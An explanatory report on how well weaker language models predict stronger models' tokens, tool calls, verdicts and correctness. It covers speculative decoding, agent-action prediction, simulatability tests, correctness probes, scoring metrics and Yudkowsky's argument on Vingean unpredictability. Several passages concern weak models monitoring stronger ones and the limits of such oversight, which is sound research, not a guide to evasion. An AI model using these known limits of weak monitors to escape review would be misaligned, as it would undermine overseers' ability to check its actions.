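# How well weaker language models predict stronger models' outputs and actions

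## What it means for one language model to predict another

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly working out what is likely to come next. Weaker models are usually cheaper and faster than stronger ones, and a good deal of engineering depends on how often a weaker model can anticipate what a stronger one will write, answer or do. A correct guess lets a system start work before the slower model has finished. Prediction also matters for oversight, since some developers have a weaker model review what a stronger one does. In this report, the *target* is the model whose behaviour someone wants to anticipate, and the *predictor* is the model used to anticipate it.

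In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict the next step of a web-browsing program running on the more capable GPT-5-mini. The program worked on 812 tasks across shopping sites, forums and content management sites. The predictions were meant to save time by letting a system open the predicted page while GPT-5-mini was still deciding. In one sample miss, the page showed a list of products, and GPT-4.1-mini predicted a click on element 7, but GPT-5-mini clicked element 12. This counts as a failure because the system has loaded the wrong page. With only the history of the current task, GPT-4.1-mini predicted the whole step correctly 19.8% of the time.

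Whether 19.8% is a good score depends on what a simple guessing strategy would have scored and on how predictable GPT-5-mini is.

### Tokens, sampling and agents

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are its *next-token distribution*. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Usually it *samples*, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give improbable tokens a better chance.

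Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, noted that all sampling settings, such as temperature, amount to sampling from an adjusted distribution. Always taking the top token, for instance, is the same as setting every other token's probability to zero. So when a model's temperature changes, the distribution a predictor has to match changes too.

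An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the task, writes its reasoning, and issues a *tool call*, a structured request to other software, containing a tool's name and a set of arguments. For example, a customer-service agent might call a tool named get_order_details with an order number as its argument. The result goes into the agent's text, and the loop repeats. The agent's *trajectory* is the whole record of its reasoning, calls and results. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category of actions, treating a chatbot's reply, a button click and a chess move as calls that the agent issues before waiting for a response.

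### Imitation, forecast and training

The simplest way to predict a model's output is to give the same task to another model and treat its answer as the prediction. This is *prediction by imitation*. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Speculate While You Reason*. Each time their agent was about to call a tool, they gave a smaller model from the same family the trajectory so far, followed by a fixed line of reasoning that ended by announcing a tool call. They took the call the smaller model then wrote as its prediction, without asking it anything about the larger model. The method works to the extent that both models would do the same thing in the same situation, and when the predictor cannot do the task, its own wrong answer becomes its prediction.

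An *explicit forecast* is a prediction of what the target will do, which may not be what the predictor would do. The system that Li and colleagues built makes explicit forecasts, at least in the versions with a memory. In those versions, GPT-4.1-mini could read notes on its past errors, for example that it had predicted scrolling five times when the agent clicked.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can predict another's verdicts on related cases. The predictor is given a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and the target's verdict. It must then predict the target's verdict on a second patient who differs from the first in at most two features. If the first verdict seems wrong, the predictor should forecast another wrong verdict rather than the correct one. The share of correct predictions measures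 the target's *simulatability*. Mayne and colleagues ran the test without and then with the target's explanation of its first answer, and called the difference the simulatability gain. Because a predictor that already scores 80% has little room to improve, they also divided the gain by the largest gain possible. A rise from 80% to 85% is a gain of 5 points and a normalized gain of 0.25.

A predictor can also be trained beforehand on examples of its target's behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) finetuned models on about 30,000 examples of how a given model responds to prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o, for example, can be trained to predict a Llama model (*cross-prediction*) or itself (*self-prediction*). Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour from 32.6% to 49.4%, so results from trained and untrained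 predictors are not directly comparable, even when the underlying model is the same.

### What there is to predict

A weaker model can often predict a stronger model's next token. Leviathan and colleagues give an example in which a model with 97 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote a 38-token sentence about a rise in Japan's Nikkei index with help from a model with 6 million. The larger model ran only nine times and contributed one token per run, so the smaller model supplied about 29 of the 38 tokens. Many words in a sentence of stock-market news are ones that nearly any model would predict.

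Predicting a model's final answer is a coarser task than predicting its exact text, because only the answer has to match. Two models can word every line of a solution differently and still choose option C. The long working before the answer may make it harder to predict, or easier if both models get the problem right.

Actions are harder to predict exactly because they have several parts, such as the choice of tool and the arguments passed to it. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) had the model Qwen3-32B guess its own next tool call at the start of its reasoning, on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web searches. It named the right tool 98.3% of the time but produced exactly the right arguments only 7.6% of the time. Both figures describe the same guesses, and the predictor and target are the same model, so they don't differ in capability. A 98% in one experiment and an 8% in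 another may therefore differ because one counted correct tools and the other counted exact arguments.

The last prediction target is a *property* of an output, such as whether it is correct, harmful, or an even number. Binder and colleagues asked mostly for properties, because a model asked for the output itself could just answer the prompt instead of predicting. In their example, a model told to name an animal produces "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Predicting "cat" is right 60% of the time, while predicting that the second letter is "a" is right 70% of the time, because "cat" and "bat" share that letter.

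Predicting properties of an output also lets a predictor express uncertainty. In *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a judging model looks at a screenshot and a step proposed by another model, and returns a probability that the step is right. The system keeps the best proposal if its probability reaches a threshold, 0.5 in the web tasks, and otherwise hands the step to a larger model. The judge never has to produce the step itself, which matters for oversight because a weak model may be able to recognise a bad action that it could not have foreseen.

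### Scoring a prediction

*Exact match* is the strictest measure, under which a prediction counts only if it is identical to the target's output. For a tool call, the name and every argument must agree. Ji et al. and Li et al. use it because a system cannot reuse the result of a nearly right call.

Some experiments allow several guesses and count a hit if any of them matches. Three independent guesses that are each right 23% of the time will include at least one hit about 54% of the time (1 − 0.77³), so a hit rate means little without the number of guesses allowed.

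A predictor can score well without using the prompt if one response is much more common than the others. Binder and colleagues therefore compare every score with a baseline that always gives the most common response to that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time, so a score of 78% is no evidence of predictive skill. The problem is worse for rare events. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a monitor that approves every action is right 99% of the time.

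Researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for predictions that come as scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a monitor gives two harmful actions suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful action has the higher score in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor gets 1, and one that gives every action the same score gets 0.5, however rare the harmful actions are.

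Next-token distributions can be compared by measuring their overlap. If the target gives "rose" a probability of 0.6, "fell" 0.3 and "closed" 0.1, and the predictor gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each word, or 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. This is called the *acceptance rate* (α) for that position because, in speculative decoding, a smaller model proposes tokens, the target keeps or replaces them, and α is the chance that the target keeps one. It equals one minus the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions (here 0.2). Researchers report α for a pair of models as an average over many positions.

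Two models that are often right will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models will agree on at least 81% of questions if each is 90% accurate, and at least 25% if each is 50% accurate. *Chance-corrected agreement* removes this effect. It subtracts the agreement that the two accuracies alone would produce from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take.

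Consider a target that is right 90% of the time and a predictor that is right 60% of the time, on questions with four options. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of questions. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, and since there are three wrong options, they land on the same one a third of the time, which adds 1.3%. So chance alone gives about 55% agreement. If the two models in fact agree on 65% of questions, the corrected score is

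(0.65 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.22.

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer. Goel and colleagues' full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, where these are available. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an older measure, error consistency. This is clearly the right choice for prediction, because a model that predicts B when the other model answers C has predicted incorrectly, even if both answers are wrong.

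The corrected score of 0.22 is about two-thirds of the maximum possible for these two models. The predictor is right on 60% of questions and the target on 90%, so on at least 30% of questions the target is right and the predictor is wrong, which means their answers differ. Agreement therefore cannot exceed 70%, and the corrected score cannot exceed about 0.33. This limit applies when the predictor's own answers are used as its predictions, and it falls as the gap in accuracy widens. It does not apply when the predictor is asked to forecast the target's answer, although a predictor that cannot solve the problem may still struggle to do that. The raw agreement of 65% is the more useful figure for someone who only wants to know what the target will answer, while the corrected score shows whether the two models resemble each other beyond both being fairly accurate.

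### The limit set by the target's own randomness

If a target model is asked the same question repeatedly and gives one answer 80% of the time, a predictor that always guesses that answer will be right 80% of the time. No predictor that sees only the question can do better on average, however capable it is. Over a set of questions, the maximum expected accuracy is the average frequency of the target's most common answer to each question. For example, if the target always gives the same answer to each of half the questions and gives its most common answer 60% of the time on the rest, the maximum is also 80%.

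Suppose a target model gives one answer 80% of the time and another answer 20% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer matches the target 80% of the time. A perfect copy of the target that samples its guesses matches less often, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two identical models can therefore have a low rate of exact matches.

Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, shows that two models can disagree on the top token even when their probability distributions almost fully overlap. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the predictor gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices never agree, but the distributions overlap by 98%. Meng also compared the two measures on competition mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter one. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to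 0.9, the share of drafted tokens that were the larger model's top choice fell from 0.917 to 0.836, while the overlap fell only from 0.927 to 0.915. At words like "wait" and "however", where a line of reasoning may turn either way, the top-choice share fell from 0.707 to 0.520, while the overlap rose slightly. A reader with only the top-choice figures would wrongly conclude that the smaller model had become much worse at predicting the larger one at those words.

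Researchers can get around the ceiling set by the target's randomness in two ways. They can run the target at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, as Binder and colleagues did in their main tests. Or they can have the predictor forecast the full distribution of answers. Binder and colleagues did this too, sampling 20 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and comparing the frequencies with the forecast.

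The highest accuracy a predictor can reach also depends on what it sees. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the model guessed the arguments exactly 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% when it could read the first 80%, and 97.5% at the end. By then the text already contained the random draws that shaped the search query, along with most of the thinking. Two predictors can be compared fairly only if both read the same portion of the reasoning.

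### Measuring the capability gap

The *capability gap* is how much better the target does than the predictor on a stated set of tasks. The usual shortcuts for describing this gap leave out the tasks.

Parameter count is the most common shortcut for deciding which of two models is stronger, but it is a rough one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports accuracies for six models under several conditions. In one condition, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scores 76.1% and Llama-70B, with 70 billion, scores 77.8%. In another, Qwen3-4B scores 84.3% and Llama-70B scores 60.9%. Going by parameter count, Llama-70B would be the target and Qwen3-4B the predictor, but the two are nearly equal in the first condition and Qwen3-4B is stronger in the second.

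The same model can be stronger or weaker depending on how long it reasons. In their chess experiment, Ye and colleagues used GPT-5 as both predictor and target. They set the target to reason at length, and they set the predictor to reason briefly and prompted it to guess quickly. The predictor made three guesses per move, and at least one matched the target's move 54.7% of the time. This gives some indication of how well quick play predicts careful play, but not of how well a small model predicts a large one, so the result should not be plotted on the same chart as results for models of different sizes.

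The number of attempts also matters. Mao and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model is more likely than a 2-billion-parameter model to get a step right in one attempt, but that four attempts by the smaller model include a correct step about as often as one attempt by the larger. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one. A benchmark score implicitly reflects the benchmark's rules on time, tools and retries, which may differ from the rules under which the prediction took place.

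Researchers disagree about what determines accuracy once these things are held constant. One view is that the capability gap itself limits prediction, since a player who could foresee every move of a stronger opponent would already play as well. Another is that stronger models are easier to predict because they answer more consistently and are right more often. A third is that similarity matters most, so a weak model that shares the target's training and habits of error would predict it better than a more capable model that doesn't. A fourth is that the target has an advantage in predicting itself because it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about its own behaviour that another model cannot get by observing it.

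## The view that a wider capability gap makes prediction harder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, gave a well-known argument for this view in his October 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*. Suppose a chess player could predict every move that a better player would make. At each turn, she could play the move the better player would make in her position. She would then play just as well as the better player, which contradicts the assumption that she was weaker. So a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves.

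The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, because anyone who could would play chess as well as Deep Blue. The article is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

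Yudkowsky also held that the result of a stronger player's moves is easier to predict than the moves. Someone playing Deep Blue has little idea where it will move next, but can be nearly certain of losing. He called this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. A person playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each move it might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The person's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the person should expect to lose sooner, because the move is probably stronger than they realized. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The person can hold both expectations because a forecast for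 one move does not determine what happens over a whole game, and nobody can work through every possible continuation.

Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone can learn the best play, so a more intelligent opponent has no better moves to surprise them with.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. However, the chess argument rules out only perfect prediction. A single move can decide a chess game, so a weaker player might foresee 39 of an opponent's 40 moves and lose because of the other one. The argument therefore applies equally to predictors that are right 97% of the time and 20% of the time. Closing the capability gap also does not guarantee good predictions, because two equally strong players may prefer different moves.

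### A limit on prediction by imitation

For questions with one right answer each, the argument can be turned into a number. The 70% maximum for a target with 90% accuracy and a predictor with 60% is one case of a general limit. Suppose the target gets a share T of the questions right, and the predictor gets a smaller share P right. Let x be the share that only the target gets right, and y the share that only the predictor gets right. Questions that both models get right add equally to T and P, so

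T − P = x − y.

Since y cannot be negative, x is at least T − P. On each of the questions counted in x, the target gives the right answer and the predictor gives a wrong one, so the prediction fails. Therefore

agreement ≤ 1 − (T − P).

Agreement also has a minimum of T + P − 1. The target misses 1 − T of the questions and the predictor misses 1 − P, so even if they never miss the same question, both are right, and therefore agree, on the rest.

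If the target answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the predictor answers 60 correctly, they can agree on at most 70. This happens only if the predictor misses all 10 questions that the target misses and gives the same wrong answers. Agreement is lowest, at 50 questions, if the predictor gets all 10 of those questions right, because both models are then right on only 50 questions and agree on no others. Where a real pair falls between 50% and 70% depends on how many errors the two models share.

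| Target's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In all these cases, the difference between the lowest and highest figures is twice the target's error rate, so it shrinks as the target improves. If the target is never wrong, the predictor matches it as often as the predictor itself is right.

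A wider accuracy gap lowers the maximum possible agreement between the two models, but their actual agreement can rise. Suppose the predictor's accuracy stays at 60% while the target's improves from 70% to 90%. The maximum falls from 90% to 70%. But if the questions have four options and the models' errors are independent, actual agreement rises from 46% to about 55%, because the target correctly answers more of the questions that the predictor gets right.

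The limit applies to the average over a set of questions, so it doesn't show which predictions will fail. In the best case for the 90% and 60% pair, the predictor matches the target on every question the predictor gets right. If the predictor could also identify those questions, a user could rely on it for those 60 out of every 100 and send the other 40 to the target. The user would then have no failed predictions, even though the predictor's agreement over the full set was only 70%.

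The maximum still holds when a question has several right answers, since a right answer always differs from a wrong one, but the minimum does not, because two correct programs can have different code. This is one reason exact match on agents' tool calls can be much lower than expected from the models' accuracies.

Neither limit applies to a predictor that forecasts a property of the answer, such as whether it is correct. If the target answers 90% of the questions correctly, a model that answers only 60% correctly can still make forecasts that are 90% accurate by predicting for every question that the target will be right.

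### Predicting whether the stronger model will be right

For a model that answers questions, getting the answer right is the closest equivalent to winning at chess. Always predicting success becomes more accurate as the target improves, so in that sense a strong model's results are easy to predict. But this doesn't help someone decide which of the target's answers to trust. For that, a weaker model would have to predict which questions the target will get wrong.

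Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested this on six benchmarks, with two stronger models as targets and fifteen openly available models as predictors. The predictor read each question and turned it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. It did not answer the question or see the target's answer. Zhu and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to estimate from the embedding the chance that the target would answer correctly. They trained it on questions for which they already knew whether the target had succeeded.

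With Llama3-8b, one of the smaller predictors, the AUROC was 83.4% on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 64.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects). Random guessing would score 50% on either. Keeping only the answers to which the probe assigned higher confidence improved the targets' accuracy by up to 17.9%.

Zhu and colleagues found that the predictor's size did not by itself determine how well the method worked. Performance depended more on what they call representational compatibility, meaning how well the weak model's embeddings fit the pattern of the strong model's successes. If compatibility just means that the embeddings separate the target's right answers from its wrong ones, this explanation nearly restates the result. But the finding about size counts against a simple version of the capability-gap view, in which a larger predictor always predicts the target's successes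 better.

The method was weaker on benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning, such as SuperGPQA, and a probe trained on one dataset worked poorly on others. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method only for questions similar to the training examples. They were less cautious in their 2024 workshop paper, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, where they described smaller models as predicting a frontier model's factual correctness "with high accuracy".

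### Why trivia is easier to forecast than exam questions

Lucky guesses can explain only part of the difference between TriviaQA and MMLU. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question still guesses it correctly a quarter of the time, and no probe can predict which guesses will succeed. Suppose a target knows the answers to 70% of the questions and guesses the rest, which gives it 77.5% overall, and that a probe separates known from unknown questions with an AUROC of 83.4%, as on TriviaQA. The lucky guesses would lower the probe's measured AUROC to about 80%, still far above the 64.3% on MMLU. Guesses between two remaining options would add more noise, but probably not enough to explain the rest of the difference.

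A shortage of training examples is also an unlikely explanation. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), similar probes trained on models' own activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text) reached nearly their best performance with 2,560 examples on almost all the datasets.

The most likely explanation is that the wording of a trivia question reveals more about its difficulty than the wording of an exam question does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that these alone accounted for much of a probe's success on factual questions. A question about a famous actor is probably easier than one about a minor medieval bishop, whatever the question asks. An exam question may contain only common words and still be hard because it depends on a fine distinction between two options or on several steps of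 calculation. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, keeping only the names and nouns destroyed the information the probe had relied on.

Other results also suggest that reasoning is harder to forecast than recall. In *No Answer Needed*, a probe trained on TriviaQA worked fairly well on other sets of factual questions, but neither the probe nor any of the comparison methods carried over well to GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems.

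### Question difficulty or knowledge of the target

A probe that predicts a target's successes may have learned very little about that target. If obscure questions are hard for every model, the probe can do well just by recognising them.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each target model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations as it processed the question (self-prediction), and others used the activations of the other two models (cross-prediction). Over the full sets of questions, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

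Ashuach and colleagues propose that this happens because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that only detected whether Llama would be right would therefore also correctly predict whether Qwen would be right on about 80% of the factual questions. To remove this effect, the researchers did not retrain the probes but scored them only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

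On these questions, the probes lost most of their predictive power. Ashuach and colleagues report the lead of the target's own probe over the best probe from another model, both in AUROC and as a share of the room for improvement, and the other probe's score can be calculated from these two figures. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another factual set, the best probe from another model had an AUROC of roughly 0.72 to 0.81 on the full sets but only about 0.5 on the disagreements, no better than guessing. The target's own probe had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.015 to 0.034. In mathematics it had no advantage.

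This is strong evidence that such probes mainly measure how hard a question is for models in general. The test is severe because it uses only questions on which the two models disagree, which removes everything they have in common. But a user who wants to know where a particular target model will differ from others needs the information that the probes lacked.

Ashuach and colleagues also ran the test with a larger target, Qwen-3-32B, and the smaller models as predictors. On the full factual sets, the best probe on a smaller model's activations did at least as well as the probe on Qwen-3-32B's own activations. So a gap of about fourfold in parameter count did not make the target's successes harder to predict. This is what one would expect if the probes mainly measure question difficulty.

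Some of the signal seems to be specific to the target. In *No Answer Needed*, probes on a model's own activations carried over to specialised factual questions better than a method using only features of the question's text. The signal was strongest for the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B. Because these are self-predictions, they do not show that a weaker model could pick up the same signal.

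### Judging an answer after seeing it

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does, both before and after the predictor has seen the answer. They first trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama has no special knowledge of its own abilities. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate. The two results may be close only because neither model learned much from the question.

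When the predictors could also read the answer, Qwen2.5-72B judged the correctness of both its own and Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly. The capability gap does matter here, because a model that knows the right answer can check whether the target gave it.

A much smaller model can still do well at this task with the right training. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including Llama3-70B. It then judged Llama3-70B's MMLU answers with an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.584 for Llama's own confidence in them. The comparison favours Qwen3-8B, since Llama was not trained for the task. Qwen3-8B's advantage over Qwen3-32B, a stronger model that was not among the eight, was much smaller, at 0.877 to 0.861.

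Most of what Qwen3-8B learned applied across targets. Xiao and colleagues removed the target's name from the training prompts in a version where the model saw only the question and the chosen option. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, and AUROC hardly changed, from 0.852 to 0.847. The trained model also judged the answers of Phi-3-mini, which it had never seen, better than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini did (0.876 against 0.853).

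These scores are not directly comparable with the 64.3% that Zhu and colleagues found on MMLU, because their predictor had to forecast success before the target answered, while Qwen3-8B had an answer to check. A user who wants to avoid the cost of running the target needs the forecast, but the later judgement is good enough for someone reviewing work the target has already done.

### Models that forecast their own grades

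In several experiments from 2026, models forecast their own success, so these experiments don't test whether a weaker model can predict a stronger one. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters to predict whether a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade an answer they had not yet written as "great", "ok" or "bad". Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, while the models that reason at length before answering often did better.

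Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a report card listing its most common grade on each of five datasets, which helped the smaller models most. They also trained four small models on past grades. The training raised average forecast accuracy by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B and by 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, but did not help the smallest model, MobileLLM 0.9B. Much of the gain may come from learning the most common grade. A model with a billion parameters rarely solves a competition mathematics problem, so it can forecast its grade accurately by predicting "bad" every time. Ashley and colleagues note that the forecasts were better for smaller models, whose grades varied less.

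*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe of a model's activations, taken 48 tokens into its reasoning, to predict whether its final answer would be correct. In the main analysis, which covered only responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.758. Question difficulty could explain this result, so the study also compared the activations with a baseline that used the model's token probabilities and features of the question. On a fresh set of 599 questions, the activations improved on this baseline by 0.053, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true improvement could be zero.

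### Forecasts without a stronger predictor

Methods other than language models can also predict whether a model will answer correctly. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used a method from educational testing to forecast the results of 41 models on mathematics questions. They labelled each question with the abilities it requires, out of a list of 35, and used each model's past answers to estimate its strength in each ability. They then combined these estimates with the labels of new questions to forecast the model's success on them. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark, and 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from a different one.

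These forecasts use a record of each target's successes and failures, so they don't require a weaker model to match the target's ability. But they may also reflect how hard questions are for models in general. Problems that need many steps are harder for most models, and a label for multi-step problem solving would indicate that difficulty without any information about a particular target. Two of Zhang and colleagues' baselines, a model's overall accuracy and a single ability score, give every new question the same forecast, so their AUROC is always 0.5. A stronger baseline would forecast each result from how the other 40 models did on questions with the same labels.

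*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) tests prediction across a capability gap more directly, though it forecasts a model's activations rather than its correctness. The study took the activations of Qwen2.5, an older model, while it read a prompt, and used them to forecast the activations that the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 would have while answering. With enough training data, these forecasts kept most of the accuracy of forecasts made from the newer models' own activations. The limit on prediction by imitation does not apply here because Qwen2.5 did not have to write the newer models' answers.

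## The view that stronger models are easier to forecast

A stronger model may be easier to forecast than a weaker one because it applies its criteria more consistently. Suppose a strong model diagnoses heart disease mainly from the type of chest pain, while a weak model sometimes changes its diagnosis when only the wording of the case changes. An observer who has seen a few of the strong model's diagnoses can probably guess the next one, even if the diagnoses are wrong, because a model that makes the same mistake every time is as easy to forecast as one that makes no mistakes. The observer also needs less information about a consistent model, because a rule learned in one setting applies in others.

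### Forecasting verdicts on similar cases

Mayne and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind in January 2026 on 18 targets, ranging from Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five models made the predictions, and four of them were also targets. The questions came from seven datasets, and each had two possible answers. In six datasets, the target reads a short description of a person and judges, for example, whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

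Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset, or 7,000 in all. The predictor saw the target's verdict on the first case and forecast the target's verdict on the second, first without the target's explanation and then with it. They instructed the predictor to simulate the target's reasoning even where the predictor disagreed.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the five predictors averaged 74.0% without explanations and 81.4% with them. That is a rise of 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, or a normalized gain of about 0.28.

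| Target | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
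| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 |

Without explanations, the smallest targets were the hardest to forecast, which fits the view. Forecasting accuracy rose by more than six points from Qwen 3 0.6B to Qwen 3 8B, but then levelled off. The eight proprietary targets, at 69.5% to 74.6%, were hardly easier to forecast than Qwen 3 8B. Targets that judged more cases correctly tended to be more predictable, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the 18 models and about 0.6 without the three smallest.

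The targets' randomness explains little of the predictors' errors. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B repeatedly on the same questions to find their most common answers. The ceilings they report imply that an observer who always forecast those answers would have been right about 94% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual predictors were right 71% of the time for both.

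### Stronger and weaker predictors

The choice of predictor made a large difference to accuracy. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B was right 65.0% of the time, gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model) 66.9%, Gemma 3 27B 68.2%, GPT-5 mini 77.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 79.4%.

These scores cover about 122,000 forecasts for each of the three open models, but under 20,000 each for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The counts in the paper's appendix imply that the smaller samples include only the three GPT-5 targets. Those targets don't seem to have been unusually easy, so they don't appear to give GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash an unfair advantage. Combining these scores with the averages for each target suggests that the three open models were right about 66.7% of the time on the GPT-5 targets, the same as on all 18. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 78.7%, so their lead on the same targets is about 12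 points.

The capability gap can widen because the target is stronger or because the predictor is weaker. Here, a stronger target left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly, while a weaker predictor lowered it substantially. A chart of accuracy against the size of the gap would hide this difference.

### A rule that never predicts a change

Without explanations, every predictor too often predicted that the target would change its verdict. On pairs where the target gave the same verdict twice, Qwen3-32B wrongly forecast a change 38.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 17.2%. A rule that always forecast "no change" would be right on all of these pairs but wrong on all the others.

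The rule's score is therefore the share of verdicts that stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues do not report this share, but given their other figures it can be at most about 90%. If it were higher, the forecasts in which Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change would alone exceed its total error rate of 35.0%. The rule would beat Qwen3-32B if more than 65% of verdicts stayed the same, which seems likely for cases that differ in at most two features out of eight or more.

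The rule would do especially well on Qwen 3 0.6B, which almost always gave the same answer throughout a dataset. Someone who had seen twenty of its answers could forecast the rest nearly perfectly, yet the five predictors were right only 65.7% of the time. Contrary to the view, one of the steadiest targets also had one of the lowest scores. Mayne and colleagues note that Qwen 3 0.6B behaved least like the predictors. That difference probably explains its low score, since a predictor that would change its own answer may predict that the target will too.

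Even a real change of verdict is weak evidence about a target's criteria. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that any edit to a question also changes its surface wording, and recommends comparing the edit's effect with that of rewordings that keep the meaning. Without that comparison, a verdict that changes when a patient's age is edited may show only that the target is sensitive to small changes in the text.

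### What explanations add

Explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 targets, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and they helped the weaker predictors more. The three open models gained 11 to 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but they also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, just under a quarter compared with about a third for the open models. With an explanation, the open models did about as well as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash did without one.

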